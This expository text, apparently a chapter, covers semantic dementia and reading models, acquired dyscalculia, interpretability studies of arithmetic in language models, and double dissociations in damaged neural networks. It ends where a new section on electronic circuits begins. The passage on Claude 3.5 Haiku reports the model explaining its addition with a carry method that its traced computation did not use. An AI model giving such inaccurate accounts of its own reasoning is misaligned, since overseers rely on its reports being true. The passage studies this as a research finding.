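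Lexical decision gave the DRC's supporters another argument. *Computational modelling of the effects of semantic dementia* (2010) argues that the triangle network used for the 51 patients cannot reproduce how people with the disease perform this task, and concludes that the DRC accounts better for acquired reading disorders in general. Supporters of the triangle model have evidence from other tasks. In 2006 Karalyn Patterson and colleagues gave 14 people with semantic dementia six tasks, including spelling, forming past tenses and copying drawings from memory. Every patient was impaired on rare, untypical items in every task. If people rely on meaning to process untypical items in general, the loss of meaning alone explains all six results, whereas the anatomical explanation requires the disease to have reached several further areas in all 14 patients.

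### Brain scans and later patients

Brain scans could test the anatomical explanation. If the disease has to spread beyond the front of the temporal lobes before it impairs the reading of exception words, patients whose damage is still confined there should read those words normally. In 2005 Brian Gold and colleagues studied six mild cases. As a group, the patients had significantly thinner cortex only at the front tips of the temporal lobes, yet five of the six already had surface dyslexia.

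Coltheart and colleagues had suggested that the lexical route lies towards the back of the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain. Two of the 51 patients had surface dyslexia with no shrinkage there. One of them, B.S., read 95 per cent of common regular words but only 50 per cent of rare exceptions, and a scan eleven months later still showed the area intact. These results count against that location but do not refute the DRC, which does not assign its components to places in the brain. They do leave its supporters without an identified area whose damage would explain the association.

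Playfoot, Billington and Tree (2018) tested and scanned two patients at different stages of the disease and reached a different conclusion in *Reading and visual word recognition ability in Semantic Dementia is not predicted by semantic performance*. They found little evidence that exception reading or lexical decision declined in step with knowledge of meanings. New shrinkage in particular brain areas, some outside the front of the temporal lobes, seemed to explain the reading problems better. Two patients are too few to overturn an association found in 51, and the triangle model allows people to differ in how much meaning they can lose before their reading suffers. But it also implies that once a person's exception reading has begun to fail, further loss of meaning should make it worse. Repeated scans and reading tests in larger groups could establish whether these two patients are unusual.

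## Arithmetic errors in patients and in language models

Arithmetic, like reading aloud, combines what people have memorised with what they can work out. Most adults remember that 8 × 7 is 56, but have to work out 83 − 47. Psychologists have studied errors to learn how people store the memorised facts and whether brain damage can remove them without affecting the ability to work out answers.

### Operand errors and problem size

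In 1985 Jamie Campbell and David Graham asked adults to answer single-digit multiplication problems as fast as they could. The adults were wrong about 8 per cent of the time, and roughly four in five of their mistakes were operand errors, in which the wrong answer is correct for a neighbouring problem. An example is 8 × 7 = 48, where 48 is the answer to 8 × 6. *Language does arithmetic* cites several later studies in which operand errors were also the majority, even among highly proficient adults.

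Some operand errors would occur by chance. The multiplication table from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9 contains 31 different products, 30 of which are wrong answers to 8 × 7. Of these, 14 are multiples of 8 or 7 that would count as operand errors. A person who picked among the 30 at random would therefore make an operand error about 47 per cent of the time, well below the observed rate.

The usual explanation for errors such as 8 × 7 = 48 is that people store multiplication facts in a network. Seeing 8 × 7 activates 56, but also 48 and 63, and people sometimes retrieve one of these neighbours instead. But a person who added up eights and lost count after six of them would also say 48. Adults usually answer within a second or so, which leaves little time for adding eights. There is also evidence that neighbouring facts become active automatically. Sapir-Yogev and Ashkenazi (2025), in *Automatic activation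 of the shared-digit network in the solution of complex multiplication*, report their earlier finding that a single-digit problem activates all the others that share a digit with it.

People are also slower and less accurate on problems with larger numbers, such as 9 × 8 compared with 2 × 3 (the problem-size effect). *The neural bases of the multiplication problem-size effect across countries* describes one explanation, that children practise large problems less often, so the answers are weaker in memory and are subject to more interference from neighbouring answers. Another explanation is that people sometimes calculate the answers to large problems instead of recalling them.

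The effect is therefore weaker evidence for a network than operand errors are. It may also have a different cause. *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting* argues that people solve very small sums by rapid, automatic counting. Response times increased with size when both numbers were between 1 and 4, but not for other additions with totals from 7 to 10, where the average slope was −5 milliseconds. Campbell's network model predicts similar effects in both ranges.

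### Lost facts and preserved understanding

Acquired dyscalculia is an impairment of arithmetic caused by brain damage. In 1982 Elizabeth Warrington described a doctor who had become slow and unreliable at simple sums after a haemorrhage on the left side of his brain. Asked for 5 + 7, he answered "13 roughly". He could still explain what the operations meant and give sensible estimates. Warrington concluded that he had lost ready access to arithmetic facts but kept his understanding of numbers.

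Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Annamaria Basili described a similar patient, MW, in 1985. MW often failed to recall multiplication facts but could work some of them out. For 7 × 7, he could take 7 × 10 and subtract 7 × 3, which requires understanding multiplication. In 1997 Margarete Delazer and Thomas Benke reported the opposite pattern in a patient who still knew many multiplication facts but no longer understood how to use them to solve related problems. These cases suggest that knowing the facts and understanding the operations depend on at least partly different components.

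McCloskey and his colleagues also used patients to study which answers people store individually. Their patient PS was wrong on nearly all problems with a zero, such as 0 × 6, and then began to answer them all correctly at the same time. Problems with other numbers did not improve together. If PS had stored the answer to each zero problem separately, there would be no reason for the answers to recover all at once, so a single rule that anything times zero is zero explains the recovery better.

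### Opposite losses in multiplication and subtraction

Some patients are much worse at one arithmetic operation than at another. Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described two of them, BOO and MAR, in 1997. BOO had trouble with all kinds of verbal routines and was severely impaired at multiplication, but subtraction was relatively spared. MAR was much worse at subtraction than at multiplication. MAR could count easily but could not say which number lies halfway between two others, so the impairment seemed to affect the understanding of quantities.

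Dehaene and Cohen explained the contrast by how people learn the operations. Children recite multiplication tables, so they can recall a product as the end of a memorised phrase. They seldom memorise subtractions, so they have to solve them by thinking about quantities. If this is right, a patient whose main problem is with number words should lose multiplication and keep subtraction.

Cohen, Dehaene and colleagues (2000), in *Language and calculation within the parietal lobe*, tested this prediction on ATH, a woman of 55 with aphasia after a stroke. She misread about half of the numbers they asked her to read aloud, but she could mark a number's place on a scale accurately and say which of two numerals was larger. They then gave her matched sets of 36 problems:

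| | Subtraction errors | Addition errors | Multiplication errors | Division errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken problems and answers | 3 | 12 | 27 | not tested |
| Written digits | 1 | 1 | 17 | 22 |
| Written digits, with the same answers as the multiplication problems | 1 | 5 | – | – |

The last row deals with a possible resource artefact. Products are often two-digit numbers, while the answers to the first set of subtractions had only one digit, so multiplication might have been harder because she had to produce longer answers. But when the subtraction and multiplication problems had the same answers, she still made only one error in subtraction, compared with 17 in multiplication.

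The patient's errors suggest that she still understood quantities. When asked for 7 + 5, she said "a dozen... eleven perhaps" while holding up ten fingers and then two. Her wrong answers to multiplication problems also tended to be larger when the correct answers were larger (a correlation of 0.64).

How ATH subtracted is less certain. In Dehaene's theory, the mental representation of quantity is approximate, yet her subtractions were almost perfect. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the representation is precise enough for small numbers. They could not rule out some counting, because they had not recorded her response times. MAR's case shows that counting alone is not enough for subtraction, but counting could have made an approximate system look exact.

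### Three theories of number processing

These cases became evidence in a dispute about how the mind codes numbers. McCloskey proposed that people convert every number, whether they see "7" or hear "seven", into a single abstract code before they calculate. Dehaene's triple-code model has one code for written digits, one for number words and one for quantities. Dehaene (2002) describes two-way routes connecting all three codes in the left hemisphere, and no code for number words in the right. Campbell and James Clark proposed an "encoding complex", in which a number activates several codes at once and these codes influence one another.

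| Theory | What it implies about losing single operations |
|---|---|
| Single abstract code | each operation has its own processes, so any combination of losses is possible |
| Triple code | multiplication fails with the verbal code and subtraction with the quantity code, and addition should never be the only one to fail |
| Encoding complex | losses depend on which codes a person has learned to use for each problem and on how the problem is presented |

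PS made errors at similar rates and of similar types whether problems appeared as digits, words or dots, which supported the single abstract code. Campbell and Clark replied that healthy adults make more errors when problems appear as words, and that words slow them more when the numbers are large. If words only took longer to read, the delay should be about the same for small and large numbers. McCloskey and his colleagues thought that differences in reading could still explain the results. PS's scores do not settle the matter either, since a patient might translate words and dots into digits before calculating.

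The triple-code model makes the riskiest prediction, that addition cannot be impaired relative to both multiplication and subtraction (Cohen and colleagues, 2000). People can add by recalling memorised facts or by working from quantities. A patient who has lost only one of these methods should still be able to add, and a patient who has lost both should also fail at multiplication and subtraction. In 2001, van Harskamp and Cipolotti described three patients with selective impairments, one in subtraction, one in multiplication and one in addition.

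The triple-code model does not easily explain the patient with impaired addition. Its supporters would have to assume something specific to addition, such as a separate store of sums. Pesenti, Seron and Vanderlinden (1994), in *Selective Impairment As Evidence for Mental Organization of Arithmetical Facts*, had already argued for separate stores based on a patient, BB, who could still subtract. McCloskey's theory allows for all these patients, but it would also have allowed for any others, so they support it only weakly. It also doesn't explain why ATH's problems with multiplication should accompany problems with number words. That association might be an accident of anatomy, as in Gerstmann syndrome, but Cohen and colleagues predicted it before testing her calculation.

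The lesions do not clearly identify a store of multiplication facts. Researchers had proposed two neighbouring areas of the left parietal lobe as its location. In *Does the left inferior parietal lobule contribute to multiplication facts?*, van Harskamp, Rudge and Cipolotti (2005) described a patient with a severe and selective impairment of multiplication and division, with damage mainly in the left temporal lobe. An earlier patient had damage in the proposed areas but could still multiply. In *A neural disconnection hypothesis on impaired numerical processing*, Klein, Moeller and Willmes (2013) suggest looking at the connections between areas, since a patient whose store is intact but cut off would also fail to recall facts. *Single-digit arithmetic processing*, which mapped the lesions of a group of patients, found that impairments in multiplication, addition and subtraction were associated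 with damage to partly different pathways.

### Wrong answers that are close digit by digit

Psychologists have to infer how a patient encodes numbers from the patient's errors, whereas researchers can look for a language model's code directly. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) started from the errors that models make, then tested whether the models use the code those errors suggested.

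Researchers gave Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model that reads any number up to 999 as one piece of text, 5,000 problems in which it had to add seven numbers. Most of its wrong answers differed from the right one by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, likely wrong answers are numbers like 633 or 823. If the model represented each number as a quantity, like a point on a line, its wrong answers should cluster just above and below the right one, at numbers like 831 or 834. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of the errors affected only one digit of the answer, often not the last.

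A second task, in which the model had to choose the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit, gave similar evidence. The model was right 94 per cent of the time when the units differed, 97 per cent when the tens did and 92 per cent when the hundreds did. If it compared numbers by their positions on a number line, it should have done best when the hundreds differed, because 121 is much farther from 821 than from 128.

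Levy and Geva proposed that the model stores each digit separately, as a point on a circle:

circle(d) = [cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10)]

Each step from one digit to the next is a turn of 36 degrees around a circle, so 9 lies next to 0. To test this, researchers trained probes, simple calculations used to estimate a property from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered all the digits of a number 91 per cent of the time, but the whole number as a single value less than 1 per cent of the time. For most bases other than 10, their accuracy was at most about 20 per cent. Mistral 7B, which reads numbers one digit at a time, gave similar results. The result is more surprising in Llama, which receives "375" as one unit and has to learn from text that it contains a 3, a 7 and a 5.

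A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Levy and Geva changed the model's internal code for a digit and checked whether the answer changed to match. They gave the model problems such as "375 + 0 =" and moved the point for one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which is the same as adding 5 and dropping any carry. Moving the point for the tens digit should turn 7 into 2 and the answer into 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 15 per cent of cases for the hundreds and units digits and 10 per cent for the tens, and about half of the answers were close to it. A similar change based on a number line succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time.

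The model therefore uses the digit code, but the code does not exactly explain most of the answers. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may also hold numbers in other forms, or that some information had already moved elsewhere before they made the change.

ATH's wrong answers suggested that she still had a sense of quantity. Cohen and colleagues could not test this by changing the quantity she had in mind and seeing whether her answer changed to match, because nobody can do that with a patient. Surgeons sometimes come closer when they stimulate the brain of a patient who is awake. In 2002 Hugues Duffau and colleagues found sites in one patient's left parietal lobe where stimulation disrupted multiplication but not subtraction, or the reverse. Stimulation can show that an area matters for a task, but it cannot change the number a patient has in mind from 7 to 2.

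### Addition by rotation and errors of ten

A code made of circles also suggests a way to add. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models and concluded that they represent a number as a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with several circles:

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), ...], for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

C is a matrix of weights, and T is the number of steps needed to go once around a circle. To add two numbers, the model can add their angles. On the circle with T = 10, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. The total is 540 degrees, which is the same angle as 180, the position of 5. On the circle with T = 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and their total of 342 is the position of 95.

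Kantamneni and Tegmark found that removing the helix from the representation of a number in GPT-J, a model from 2021, impaired addition about as much as removing the whole representation at that layer. They also found that one group of layers builds the helix of the sum and later layers turn it into an answer. They could not isolate the step that combines the angles, and the helix of the sum explained less of the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B, which may use additional methods.

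Kantamneni and Tegmark also used GPT-J's errors to test whether it had a problem with carrying. When the model gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low in 45.7 per cent of cases and 10 too high in 27.9 per cent, a pattern that would make a teacher suspect a carrying problem in a child. If GPT-J had this problem, answers that are 10 too low should occur mainly when the units add up to 10 or more, as in 36 + 59. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant tendency of this kind, so they rejected the explanation.

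Kantamneni and Tegmark next looked at the scores the model gives to every possible answer before it chooses one. These scores tend to rise and fall with a period of 10. If 95 gets a high score, 85 and 105 do too, and a small disturbance can make the model choose one of them instead. The scores also tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why answers that are too low are more common. This explanation fits the errors better than carrying does, but they did not test it by altering the scores to see whether the errors changed, as Levy and Geva's kind of test on the digit code would require.

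### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* by looking at individual units. They found that Llama 3 8B needs only about 200 units, roughly 1.5 per cent, in each of its middle and late layers to do arithmetic. Many of these units respond to a simple pattern in the problem. One responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of those answers. Others respond when the first number is even or when the answer has a certain remainder. For 226 − 68, several such units each add a little to the score of 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", meaning a collection of rules of thumb rather than a single procedure.

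The researchers identified a pattern for 91 per cent of the important units and tested the patterns by ablation. Removing the units for one heuristic lowered accuracy from 95 per cent to an average of 66 per cent on the problems to which it applied. Accuracy fell less on other problems. The loss was only partial because each problem depends on several heuristics and some units do not respond to every problem that fits their pattern.

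Nikankin and colleagues also tested two explanations for the model's wrong answers. The first was that too few heuristics apply to some problems. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, more heuristic units applied to the problems the model got wrong, so this explanation failed. The second was that the units add too little to the score of the right answer. Their total contribution was slightly lower for the errors, which gives this explanation some support.

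The helix and bag-of-heuristics accounts overlap. A unit that responds to even numbers could be reading the circle with T = 2, and one that responds to a range of answers could be reading the straight line or the largest circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that formulas based on the helix reproduced about 75 per cent of the performance of GPT-J's most important units. The accounts differ on how these pieces work together. If the model rotates a helix, the same procedure should apply to every sum, whereas a bag of heuristics can have gaps in unpredictable places. Different models may also fall at different points between the two accounts.

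In Llama 3 8B, about 45 per cent of the units important for each arithmetic operation were not important for any other operation. Damage to the units specific to one operation might impair it more than the others, even though the operations share many units. A patient who loses only multiplication could likewise have a system that is mostly shared by all four operations.

### How a model explained 36 + 59

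In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum at about 92. Another used only the last digits and applied a learned rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The two paths together are enough to find the answer, because if the estimate narrows it to the numbers from 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5.

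When asked how it got the answer, the model gave the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The trace contained no such steps. The model had probably learned the explanation from texts in which people explain addition, and learned to add by a separate process during training. The trace came from a simplified copy of the network with units that are easier to interpret, so it may have left out part of the calculation.

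Psychologists often ask patients and healthy people how they solved a problem. MW's account of 7 × 7 is better evidence of method than Claude's account of 36 + 59, because MW had failed to recall the product and reached it by the steps described. A description given after an immediate answer is weaker evidence, whether it comes from a person or a model.

The trace also suggests another way the model could be off by exactly ten. If its rough estimate were too low but the last digit were right, it would answer 85. A missed carry, scores with a period of 10 and a poor estimate of size would all produce this answer, so we cannot identify the mechanism from the error alone. A researcher could shift the estimate inside the network, leave the last digit alone and check whether the answer changes by ten.

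The models in these experiments date from 2021 to 2024 and mostly had to answer in a single step. On the same 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right and Llama 3.1 8B got 98 per cent. Levy and Geva found errors of a similar form in the larger GPT-4o when they asked it to add twenty numbers. Newer models can write out the steps of a long sum or run a program, so these errors are better evidence about what happens in a single step than about how well current models do arithmetic.

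## Double dissociations from damaged networks without modules

Psychologists were damaging much smaller networks long before anyone ablated units in Llama 3 8B. They wanted to learn whether a system can show a double dissociation between two tasks without having separate modules for them. In 1988 Shallice thought that nobody had yet produced a strong double dissociation in a properly distributed network. The main attempt since then involves reading concrete and abstract words.

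### Opposite losses of concrete and abstract words

Besides errors of meaning, such as "tree" for "forest", people with deep dyslexia confuse words that look alike, such as "scandal" and "sandals", and they cannot read nonwords. Nearly all of them read concrete words like "table" better than abstract words like "justice". P.W. is a clear case (and a different person from the PW whose naming errors Rapp and Goldrick studied). In 1981 Warrington described C.A.V., who had the opposite problem. He failed to read "milk" and "tree" but managed "applause", "evidence" and "inferior". Bullinaria gives both patients' scores:

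| Patient | Concrete words read | Abstract words read |
|---|---|---|
| P.W. | 67% | 13% |
| C.A.V. | 36% | 55% |

These scores pass Shallice's cross-over test, provided the two studies used words of similar difficulty. Some psychologists inferred separate modules for concrete and abstract nouns, but McClelland and Lupyan reject this inference in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*.

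Almost every patient with deep dyslexia makes both errors of meaning and visual errors. Errors of meaning suggest damage at or after the point where the reader reaches the word's meaning, while visual errors suggest damage before it. To explain this association with a box-and-arrow theory, we therefore have to assume at least two lesions in each of these patients.

### How the network reads a word

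In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Shallice trained a connectionist network to get from the spelling of 40 short words to their meanings, and then damaged it. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, tested which features of that network mattered and built a new version that included abstract words. It reads only through meaning, like one path of the triangle model, because they assumed that deep dyslexia has largely destroyed the other path. It reads a word as follows:

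1. A group of 32 units codes the letters.
2. The letters activate 10 intermediate units, which activate some of the 98 units that stand for features of meaning. This is the direct pathway.
3. The meaning units activate 10 clean-up units, which send activation back to them. This loop runs several times and gradually changes the pattern of meaning.
4. A second network of similar design turns the meaning into phonemes.

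The network has clean-up units because similar spellings can have unrelated meanings. "Cat" and "cot" differ by one letter, so the direct pathway tends to produce similar first patterns for them. The clean-up units then move each pattern towards the nearest familiar meaning. A stable pattern that activity settles into is called an attractor, and all the starting patterns that lead to it form its basin of attraction. The patterns for "cat" and "cot" can start close together and end up far apart if they start in different basins.

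Damage can move the starting pattern or change the edges of the basins. Given "cat", the network may then settle into the meaning of "cot", which is a visual error, or of "dog", which is a semantic one. Lesions almost anywhere in these networks produced both kinds of error more often than expected by chance, so a patient who makes both need not have two lesions. This does not explain three patients described in 1990 who made semantic errors but few visual ones.

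For the version with abstract words, Plaut and Shallice chose 20 pairs of words that differ by a single letter, such as the concrete "tart" and the abstract "tact". They gave the concrete words an average of 18.2 features of meaning and the abstract words an average of 4.7. This choice had some independent support, because Gregory Jones had found in 1985 that people can more easily state facts about words that bring an image to mind, with a correlation of 0.88 between the two measures. The part of the network that leads from letters to meaning needed 4,700 passes through the 40 words before every meaning unit was within 0.1 of its correct value.

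### Damage to the direct and clean-up pathways

Plaut and Shallice removed connections at random, repeating each amount of damage 50 times at each location. The table gives the average percentage of words the network still read correctly:

| Connections damaged | Share removed | Concrete words | Abstract words |
|---|---|---|---|
| letters to intermediate units | 20% | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| intermediate units to meaning | 10% | 54.8% | 26.6% |
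| meaning to clean-up units | 20% | 78.9% | 78.8% |
| meaning to clean-up units | 70% | 28.4% | 42.7% |
| clean-up units to meaning | 70% | 12.2% | 21.6% |

The first and fourth rows form a double dissociation that passes the cross-over test. The 27-point gap in the first row is only half of P.W.'s 54-point gap, while the 14-point gap in the fourth is closer to C.A.V.'s 19.

A concrete word has many features, which together strongly activate the clean-up units. If damage to the direct pathway leaves the first pattern incomplete, the clean-up units can often fill in the rest. An abstract word has too few features to get much of this help, so it depends more on the direct pathway. Severe damage to the clean-up pathway therefore affects concrete words more than abstract ones. Mild damage to it affects both equally, because it removes a little support from both.

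Plaut and Shallice looked inside the undamaged network for evidence of this explanation. Most clean-up units were close to fully on or fully off for concrete words, but they tended to stay near the middle of their range for abstract words, which means they had received little input. If abstract words rely on the direct pathway, their patterns should also resemble their final meanings before the clean-up units act, and more closely than those of concrete words do. Instead, the patterns for concrete words were closer to their final meanings. The clean-up units clearly matter more for concrete words, but the direct pathway does not compensate by preparing abstract words better.

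The network's errors also resembled the patients'. After damage to the direct pathway, it was more likely to read "tact" as "tart" than "tart" as "tact", and the same was true of the other pairs. Severe damage to the clean-up pathway tended to reverse this. Deep dyslexic patients likewise tend to replace a word with a more concrete one, whereas 63 per cent of C.A.V.'s visual errors were more abstract than the printed word. Plaut and Shallice themselves chose the numbers of features, so the simulation shows what would follow if concrete words had richer meanings but is not evidence that they do.

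### Opposite deficits from damage to one pathway

The percentages in the table are averages, but a neuropsychologist often has only one patient. In *Double dissociation without modularity*, Plaut (1995) examined individual lesions of equal size in the same network. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) summarise the results in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*. Damage to the connections from the letters mainly impaired abstract words, and damage to the connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete ones, but a random lesion in either set of connections could produce either deficit.

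The averages allow a rough estimate of how often this might happen. Suppose each of the 20 concrete and 20 abstract words is read correctly with the average probability for its type, independently of the others. After the loss of 20 per cent of the connections from the letters, the network would read more abstract words than concrete ones about 2 per cent of the time. After the loss of 70 per cent of the connections to the clean-up units, it would read more concrete words than abstract ones about 13 per cent of the time. The real rates could well differ, because one missing connection affects many words at once.

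In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett describe a single-route network that behaves similarly. They argue that its apparent double dissociations are the two ends of a bell curve of lesion effects. Most lesions have an average effect, but a few are unusually bad for one kind of item and a few for the other. This is a particular danger for a field that publishes striking cases. By 1993 researchers had reported more than 30 people with deep dyslexia but only one person like C.A.V., so he could in principle be the rare exception among patients with the same kind of damage.

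This is not very likely for C.A.V. On the same rough assumptions, damage to the connections from the letters would produce an advantage for abstract words as large as his only about once in a thousand lesions. He also did better with abstract words when matching spoken words to pictures. That task involves no print, so his problem probably lay in his knowledge of meanings, where the model places the clean-up units. In general, though, a researcher needs several patients with similar damage to know whether a deficit is typical of that damage.

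Malharin and colleagues looked for the same effect in a simpler network with no intermediate or clean-up units. Its letter units connect directly to 113 meaning units, which connect to one another. They trained ten copies, made 100 simulated patients from them and removed between 10 and 80 per cent of one set of connections. When they damaged the connections from the letters, most of the simulated patients did worse on abstract words, but some did worse on concrete words at every level of damage. When they damaged the connections among the meaning units, almost all did worse on concrete words.

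These results are weaker than they look because Malharin and colleagues set no minimum size for a deficit, so even a tiny difference in either direction counted. They also measured how far each pattern of meaning was from the correct one, not whether the network could still read the word. That distance tends to be greater for concrete words because they have more features. Given Plaut and Shallice's average feature counts, a network that activated no features at all would be 4.3 units away from a typical concrete word and only 2.2 units from a typical abstract one. This could explain some of the concrete deficits after damage among the meaning units. It cannot explain why damage to the connections from the letters mostly affected abstract words, since the measure exaggerates deficits for concrete words.

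### Living things and manufactured objects

In 1991, Martha Farah and James McClelland applied similar reasoning to knowledge of objects. Warrington and Shallice had in 1984 described patients who could identify few living things but did much better with manufactured objects. Warrington and Rosaleen McCarthy had reported the opposite pattern in other patients. The most direct explanation is that the brain stores knowledge of living and non-living things separately. Warrington and her colleagues suggested instead that people tell animals apart mainly by how they look and tools mainly by what they are for.

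To test this idea, Farah and McClelland asked people to mark descriptions of appearance and of function in dictionary definitions. The definitions of living things contained 7.7 visual descriptions for each functional one, compared with 1.4 for non-living things. The researchers then built a network with 60 units for visual features and 20 for functional features, and gave each item features in roughly these proportions:

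| | Living things | Non-living things |
|---|---|---|
| Visual features, on average | 16.1 | 9.4 |
| Functional features, on average | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| Share of all features lost if half the visual ones go | 44% | 29% |
| Share of all features lost if all the functional ones go | 12% | 42% |

As expected from the last two rows, damage to the visual units mainly impaired the network's performance on living things, and damage to the functional units mainly impaired its performance on non-living things, even though it had no units reserved for either category.

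Damage to the visual units also impaired the network's ability to retrieve the functions of living things. An item's features help activate one another, and living things have so few functional features that these could not become active without support from the visual ones. This result answers the objection that patients who have trouble with animals often forget what animals do as well as what they look like.

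E.W., whom Caramazza and Jennifer Shelton described in 1998, is a harder case. She had lost knowledge of animals, including their appearance, but still knew what objects looked like. Damage to a general store of visual features should have affected both. Caramazza and Shelton concluded that the brain has separate systems for some categories that mattered in evolution, such as animals. But one of the patients from 1984 was also poor at identifying musical instruments and gemstones, though good with parts of the body. A division by type of feature can explain at least some of this pattern, while a division between living and non-living things does not predict it. Different patients may well have different underlying problems.

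Farah and McClelland's network has two specialised components, one for each type of feature, so it is not an example of a double dissociation without modules. But a psychologist who inferred from its failures that it had one component for living things and another for non-living things would be wrong about both.

McClelland and Lupyan give an example in which the two deficits do not even come from damage to two parts of a network. They trained one network to form the past tense of regular verbs, such as "liked", and of exceptions. In one version they removed 80 per cent of the connections before training. In another, they left the network intact but often omitted the regular ending from the examples it learned from, since a child with a hearing or language problem might miss the faint sound at the end of "liked":

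| Network | Regular verbs correct | Exceptions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100% | 100% |
| Few connections | 75% | 22% |
| Ending often missing from the examples | 38% | 97% |

If two groups of children had these scores, a psychologist might infer separate systems for rules and exceptions. McClelland and Lupyan do not claim that their simulation is realistic, since a real hearing problem would affect exceptions too. The simulation also concerns impairments present while a child is learning, whereas the most sceptical work on networks concerns adults who have a stroke after learning the past tense.

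### What happens in larger networks

Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small networks on a rule with exceptions. One had 8 input units, 16 hidden units between input and output, and 8 output units. For most inputs, it had to copy the eight digits. If the first four were 1111 or 0000, it had to reverse each of the last three, so 11110010 became 11110101. There were 224 patterns that followed the main rule and 32 that followed this sub-rule. The researchers then damaged the trained network in different ways. These are some of the strongest dissociations they found:

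| Damage | Errors on the main rule | Errors on the sub-rule |
|---|---|---|
| all weights reduced by the same proportion | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| one hidden unit removed | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| another hidden unit removed | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| one connection removed | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| another connection removed | 41.5% | 0.0% |

The last two rows look like a textbook double dissociation, but each comes from the loss of a single connection, which was a reason for suspicion. The network had twice as many hidden units as it needed, yet losing one of a few influential units or connections could still make many answers wrong. These units and connections had no identifiable function of their own.

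When Bullinaria and Chater made their networks larger, damage no longer impaired the main rule more than the exceptions. They concluded in 1995 that damage to a fully distributed network without modules produces only single dissociations, with regular items surviving better than irregular ones. This fits the results from single-route reading networks, which never showed phonological dyslexia.

Bullinaria explains the effect of size by looking at how much each hidden unit contributes to the total input of an output unit. If the correct output is 1, that total has to be above about 2.2 for the output to exceed 0.9. Suppose that the total is 6 for a regular item and 3 for an irregular one. This invented example compares damage in a large network with damage in a small one:

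| | Regular item | Irregular item |
|---|---|---|
| Total before damage | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Large network, 30% of many small contributions lost | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Small network, one unit lost that contributed 5 to the regular item and −1 to the irregular one | 1.0 | 4.0 |

In the large network, both totals shrink by about the same proportion, so the irregular item always falls below 2.2 first. In the small network, the result depends on which unit is lost. Bullinaria compared the size of each contribution with the total. In a network with 30 hidden units, many single contributions were larger than their total, because positive and negative ones mostly cancelled out, but very few were in a network with 100. He advises using tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires.

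An accidental dissociation can look convincing, as one did in Hinton and Shallice's original network. After one kind of damage to its clean-up pathway, the network read 75 per cent of the names of foods but no more than 34 per cent of the words in any other category, a statistically significant difference. When Hinton and Shallice trained a second copy from different random weights and damaged it in the same way, the effect did not appear.

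The reversals Plaut found may be accidents of the same kind, since his network had only ten units in each intermediate and clean-up group. Malharin and colleagues' network has thousands of connections from its letter units, but a four-letter word activates only four of them. Each meaning unit therefore receives at most four signals directly from the letters, and losing one matters a great deal. We can't tell from either study how often damage to one pathway would produce both deficits in a system as large as the brain. The average difference between the two pathways is a safer result, because it combines many lesions and can be explained by how the network works.

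Bullinaria later found an exception to the rule that regular items survive best. A network learns an irregular item more securely if the item appears more often in training. In 1993 Virginia Marchman had reported that regular verbs were more vulnerable to damage than irregular ones, but she had trained her network on the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often. With 100 hidden units and a suitable difference in frequency, Bullinaria obtained a strong double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones. Which items suffered more could depend on the kind of damage, such as whether he removed units or connections. Even a large, fully distributed network can therefore produce a double dissociation when two properties of the items have opposing effects on how well they survive damage. Researchers studying patients can guard against this by comparing regular and irregular words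 that are equally common.

### Whether the two pathways are modules

Bullinaria accepts Plaut's result. He points out that the direct and clean-up pathways differ in how much they contribute to concrete and abstract words, so it is unsurprising that damage to each has a different effect. He thinks the only disagreement is over whether to call the pathways "modules", and he suggests, half seriously, that everyone stop using the word.

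The direct and clean-up pathways are not independent enough to be modules even in the broad sense, because the clean-up pathway needs a first pattern from the direct pathway and every word uses both. But they are separate sets of connections with different functions, and a researcher could damage one without touching the other. Plaut's title is therefore right if "modularity" means separate components for concrete and abstract words, but misleading if readers take the title to mean that the network has no specialised parts.

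Both sides accept that the parts of a system need not match the categories that dissociate. In the reading network, one part produces a rough meaning and the other corrects it. In Farah and McClelland's network, one part stores how things look and the other stores what they are for. In both networks, damage can impair either category more than the other because their items differ, on average, in how much they depend on each part. We can infer from P.W.'s and C.A.V.'s scores that reading for meaning can go wrong in at least two ways, which affect concrete and abstract words differently, but not that the brain has a store of concrete words.

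A researcher can test such an explanation with items that break the usual link between a category and the property thought to matter. If reading accuracy depends on the number of features rather than on concreteness, patients like P.W. should have trouble with concrete words that people know little about, and should read an abstract word fairly well if it has an unusually rich meaning. If accuracy depends on concreteness itself, the number of features should make no difference among equally concrete words.

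## Lesions in circuits whose design is known

The designer of an electronic circuit knows what each part does, so researchers can damage the circuit, infer its components from what fails, and check those inferences against the diagram. With a trained network, researchers first have to work out what the parts do.

### A circuit with two tasks

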